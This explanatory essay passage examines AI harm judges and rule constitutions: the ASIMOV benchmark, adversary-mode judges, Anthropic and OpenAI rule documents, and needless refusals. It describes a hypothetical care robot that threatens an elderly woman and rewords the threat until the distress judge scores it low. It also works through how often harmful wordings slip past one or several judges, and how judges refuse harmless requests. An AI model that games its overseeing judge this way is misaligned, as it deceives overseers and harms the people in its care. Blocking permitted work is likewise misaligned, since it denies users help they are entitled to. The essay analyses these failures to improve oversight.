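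Most of the instructions, about 2.3 million, came from hospital injury reports. An American surveillance system collects these reports from about 100 hospitals with 24-hour emergency departments, and the researchers used 338,265 cases from 2023. A model rewrote the cases as everyday situations. In one, a 68-year-old woman is about to stand on a chair to reach the top shelf of her closet, and the question is whether she should stand on the very edge of the chair. The rest of the benchmark consists of ethical dilemmas, some from science fiction.

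People voted on whether instructions were desirable, but only 1,140 instructions have these human labels, and 163 of those come from the injury reports. A judge's "alignment" is the share of labelled instructions on which its verdict matches the human one, so guessing scores about 50%. The researchers measured alignment in two modes. In normal mode, the judge applied the rules. In adversary mode, the prompt reversed the judge's sense of good and bad but still required it to follow its constitution. This imitates a model that an attacker has corrupted.

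| Constitution | Normal | Adversary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Two lines headed "Good Person", amended once | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 32 rules generated from images | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| The same 32 rules, amended five times | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| 128 rules generated from images, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

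The top rate of 84.3% is therefore an average that includes the sabotaged judge. In normal mode, the best constitution improved on no constitution by only about four points, and even that comparison is rough, because a judge without rules had to answer a vaguer question. The three-word constitution "Do no harm" scored 86.3% in normal mode. Most of the judge's understanding of harm evidently came from its earlier training, as the researchers note when discussing short constitutions. Long, specific rules helped mainly in adversary mode. For example, a rule against leaving a fenced area is hard to misread, even for a model with inverted values.

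The 84.3% is also the highest score among 339 constitutions, so it is probably partly due to luck. If all 339 had been equally good and their errors had been independent, the best one would still have scored about two or three points above the average by chance.

The rise from 68.7% to 80.6% came from automatic amendment. A model generates a situation in which following a rule would go wrong, rewrites the rule to cover it, and repeats this until it can find no more such situations. Asimov's First Law, for example, might stop a robot surgeon from making the first cut, so the amended version requires the robot to minimise harm. This method could be useful for distress, because an ethical risk assessment depends heavily on a designer thinking of each hazard, and a model can generate hundreds overnight, including a woman who hears so many reminders that she stops going out.

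But amendment doesn't always help. Ten rounds of amendment lowered the average score of Asimov's three laws from 75.1% to 67.7%. Heavily amended rules also became wordy and began to resemble each other.

### What injury records leave out

Hospitals create a record when someone arrives hurt, so the data would never include the care robot's owner, who is safe at home, or anyone a machine had humiliated but not injured. Each record also describes a single event, so it cannot capture a harm that builds up over a hundred skipped walks.

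The way the researchers turned reports into questions adds to the problem, because the model wrote "desirable" actions to make an injury less likely and "undesirable" ones to make it more likely. By that standard, frightening the 68-year-old out of ever climbing on a chair again would look like a good outcome. Human voters could overrule the model only on the 163 labeled instructions, and only if a question mentioned her fear.

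The generated rules in the table came entirely from the images, and the researchers chose to measure desirability because it covers more than injury. But photographs can also leave out harms other than injury. The danger to a child beside a robot arm is easy to see, but an old woman in an armchair may look fine even if she is being harmed.

The later version, ASIMOV-2.0, focuses more on physical harm, a sensible priority for machines that can seriously injure people. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) describes tests of whether models can estimate the risk and severity of injuries, respect limits such as a 10 kg load per arm, and respond to accidents about to happen in a video. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other embodied systems, calls static language-model benchmarks useful but limited even for physical harm, since worn parts, noisy sensors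 and delays can all make a real collision worse.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI fix as rules

Anthropic's first constitution for its Claude models, published in 2023, was a list of principles from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service (Fortune, 2026). In January 2026, Anthropic replaced it with a much longer document that mostly explains how to weigh competing considerations. Azar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that the company uses the new document directly in training, both to generate examples and to rank replies.

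The new constitution counts psychological harm alongside physical and financial harm, and gives no number or formula for it. Claude is supposed to consider factors such as how likely, severe and reversible a harm is, how many people it affects, whether they consented and how vulnerable they are. Anthropic accepts that clear rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot and are harder to talk a model out of, but it prefers judgement in most cases because rules often don't cover unforeseen situations and can do damage when a model follows them rigidly.

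Some protections are nevertheless firmer than others. The table gives examples, with "operator" meaning a business that builds a product on Claude.

| Behaviour | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|
| Refusing serious help with weapons capable of mass casualties | Nobody |
| Not manipulating users against their interests, for example with threats or false urgency | Not the operator |
| Giving basic safety information when a life is at risk | Not the operator |
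| Following safe-messaging guidelines on suicide | The operator, for example a medical provider |
| Suggesting professional help for personal struggles | The user, if there are no signs of risk |

None of the seven absolute prohibitions is about distress as such. Apart from the severity of weapons and cyberattacks, a good reason for this is that a refusal could itself break a ban on causing distress. Anthropic points out that Claude can always satisfy all seven prohibitions at once by refusing, just as Weld and Etzioni's agent could satisfy its constraints by doing nothing. But someone who has just lost a parent and asks for help with the eulogy may find a refusal more hurtful than a clumsy answer.

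The rule against threats in the second row of the table would directly prohibit the care robot's worst plan, the nursing-home warning, which neither a force limit nor a questionnaire would catch. The constitution applies to Claude rather than to robots in general, but a designer could borrow the sentence.

Anthropic wants Claude to voice concern about a legal but dangerous activity and then respect the person's decision. In the icy walk example, a system following this rule would warn the woman once and then let her go. Reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. When someone turns to Claude for emotional support, it should provide that support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of it.

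The constitution also rules out Herbie's solution in "Liar!", because Claude should not tell even white lies. If someone's pet has died of a preventable illness and they ask whether they could have done something differently, Claude should not claim that nothing would have helped. It can point out that hindsight makes things clearer than they were at the time, and that their grief reflects how much they cared.

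OpenAI's Model Spec similarly divides hard rules from defaults, and its policy against abusive language is only a default. Both companies therefore treat most distress as dependent on context and on what the person wants. This seems right for a roast or blunt feedback on a novel. It works less well when a user's request for cruelty may be a symptom of depression, because the request still removes the protection.

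Anthropic's constitution for Claude lets outside readers see what the company is aiming for. Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, says it contributes meaningfully to transparency and contains many concrete tools, although large parts are broad principles rather than clear-cut rules. Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution* describes the central aim as a good and wise agent that can handle moral disagreement. An inspector would find it hard to check whether a model meets that aim, and in practice another model usually does the checking.

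### Inconsistent verdicts and needless refusals

Different model judges sometimes give different verdicts on the same action, and a single judge sometimes gives different verdicts at different times. In a live demonstration of the DeepMind system, the judge correctly allowed someone to cut a banana with a knife, and it gave a violation score of 92% when a hand lay on the board instead. On another occasion, it forbade cutting the banana because a rule protected fragile items.

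The same rules can also affect two models in opposite ways. On the injury questions, Asimov's three laws lowered the score of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro from 89.7% to 87.6% and raised that of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo from 90.6% to 92.0%. Each change amounts to only two or three questions, so both may be noise. Both models are also old, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes on these questions. Still, a company that replaces the model that applies its harm rule in effect changes the rule in some cases, even if the wording stays the same.

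Some needless refusals come from the rules themselves. One generated rule was to avoid touching door handles without adult supervision, which would prevent a care robot from opening doors on its own. The researchers note that a hospital might want this rule.

Even an accurate judge can refuse too often, because most of what people ask for is harmless. Suppose the care robot checks 200 instructions a day and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones. It would refuse about two reasonable requests a day, or more than 700 a year, in a home where a dangerous instruction might come up once. Many owners would switch the check off. Anthropic tries to prevent excessive refusals by listing faults such as too many warnings, unrequested lectures and refusals over very unlikely harms, and by stating that an unhelpful reply is never automatically safe.

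Other disagreements have no correct answer, so a better judge could not settle them. The DeepMind system refused to let someone cut an egg, on the ground that an egg is a living thing. The researchers declined to call this a failure, because people disagree about it too. The clinicians who graded ChatGPT's replies to people in crisis also disagreed often, despite their shared professional training.

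Voting hides this kind of disagreement. If six people in ten find a daily reminder about ice helpful and four find it frightening, the label will be "desirable", and a perfectly aligned judge will approve the reminder for everyone. The DeepMind researchers argue that the voters should represent the people who will live with the robot. That would help in a nursing home full of anxious residents, but one anxious resident among many confident ones would still need someone to write an exception for her.

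### When a system learns from its judge

A judge that only checks finished work can make mistakes, but no system is optimizing its output to exploit them. Once a system trains on the judge's scores or uses them to choose actions, the score becomes a proxy and Goodhart's law applies.

Suppose the care robot chooses its plan by subtracting the judge's estimate of distress from the task score. As with the nurse's ratings, the robot will ask gently as long as the judge scores the nursing-home warning above 3.5 for distress. The judge might well give the threat an 8 when it is stated plainly. But if the robot tries other wordings and finds that "your family reviews your living arrangements whenever there are concerns" scores only 3, it will use that wording, and the woman will still understand the threat.

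The more wordings the system tries, the easier this becomes. If a judge wrongly passes 2% of harmful replies and its errors are independent, a system that tries 100 harmful wordings has an 87% chance of finding at least one that passes:

$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87.$$

A model can learn to exploit a judge's blind spots without any intention to deceive, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever replies score well. OpenAI's results on distress fit this pattern. Automated graders found a larger improvement than clinicians did, although they assessed different test cases, which could also explain much of the gap.

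Using several judges helps less if they share blind spots, as models that learned from similar text tend to. If three judges each pass 2% of harmful wordings independently, all three will pass the same one only 8 times in a million, and someone who tries 100 wordings has less than a 0.1% chance of getting one through. If 1% of harmful wordings fool all three, that chance rises to 63%. A fourth judge of the same kind would help little, so it would be better to add a different kind of evidence, such as whether the woman still goes out.

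A held-out measure provides that. It could be a nurse's monthly interview for the care robot, or clinicians' grades of a random sample of replies for a chatbot. If the judge's scores keep rising while the held-out measure stays flat or falls, the system is probably learning to score well with the judge without behaving better. To keep the measure held out, the developer has to avoid training on the nurse's notes as well.

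People can also review the rules themselves. The DeepMind researchers want humans to have the final say over any generated constitution, and they warn that the ones they generated are for research only. Long constitutions are hard to review. The one that scored 84.3% runs to about 298,000 characters, roughly the length of a short novel, and a careful reader would need most of a day to check it for conflicts. Another, with 32 rules and about 12,500 characters, scored 82.3% and takes less than ten minutes to read. For a robot in someone's home, rules that the family can read seem worth an alignment score two points lower. The woman's daughter could find the line about sharing safety reminders and cross it out, which she couldn't do with a reward function.
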